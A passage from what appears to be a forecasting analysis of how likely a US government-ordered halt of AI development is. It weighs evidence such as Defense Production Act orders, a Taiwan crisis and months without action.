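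A company's refusal of a binding priority order under the Defense Production Act should have a much higher likelihood ratio than an ordinary refusal. Refusing such an order can be a crime, so the government would have to enforce it or back down publicly. Companies often resist government requests, and another public dispute like Anthropic's in February would have a ratio of only about 1.2.

The estimate would not change much if the Defense Production Act lapsed for a few weeks or was renewed on the terms of H.R. 7688.

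Multiplying all these ratios together would be a mistake, because one event can cause several others. A crisis over Taiwan might lead the government to publish a shutdown plan and Congress to widen Title I. Multiplying those three ratios (3 × 3 × 2 = 18) gives a probability of 14%, well above the 8% that would follow from an actual blockade. The central estimate already reflects the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic and the Sable order, so counting them again would also be a mistake.

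### Quiet months

The estimate should fall as time passes, mainly because there is less time for a qualifying order to begin. Just under 12 months remain. If the risk is the same every month, each month without one lowers the estimate by about 0.08 percentage points, to about 0.7% in early March and 0.45% in early June. If the monthly risk instead doubled over the year as models became more capable, the June estimate would be slightly above 0.5%.

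Months without a long halt provide very little evidence about the president's willingness to order one. Suppose a determined president has a 2% chance of ordering a long halt in any six months, and a reluctant one has a 0.2% chance. If the two types seemed equally likely at first, six months without a long halt would lower the probability that the president is determined only from 50% to 49.5%.

Inaction after a serious provocation is much better evidence. If a model accidentally disabled a hospital network, the estimate would jump to about 2.7% that day. If, a month later, the government had done no more than ban the model, the estimate should be slightly lower than before the accident, because officials would not have closed a data centre despite having one of their strongest reasons to do so.
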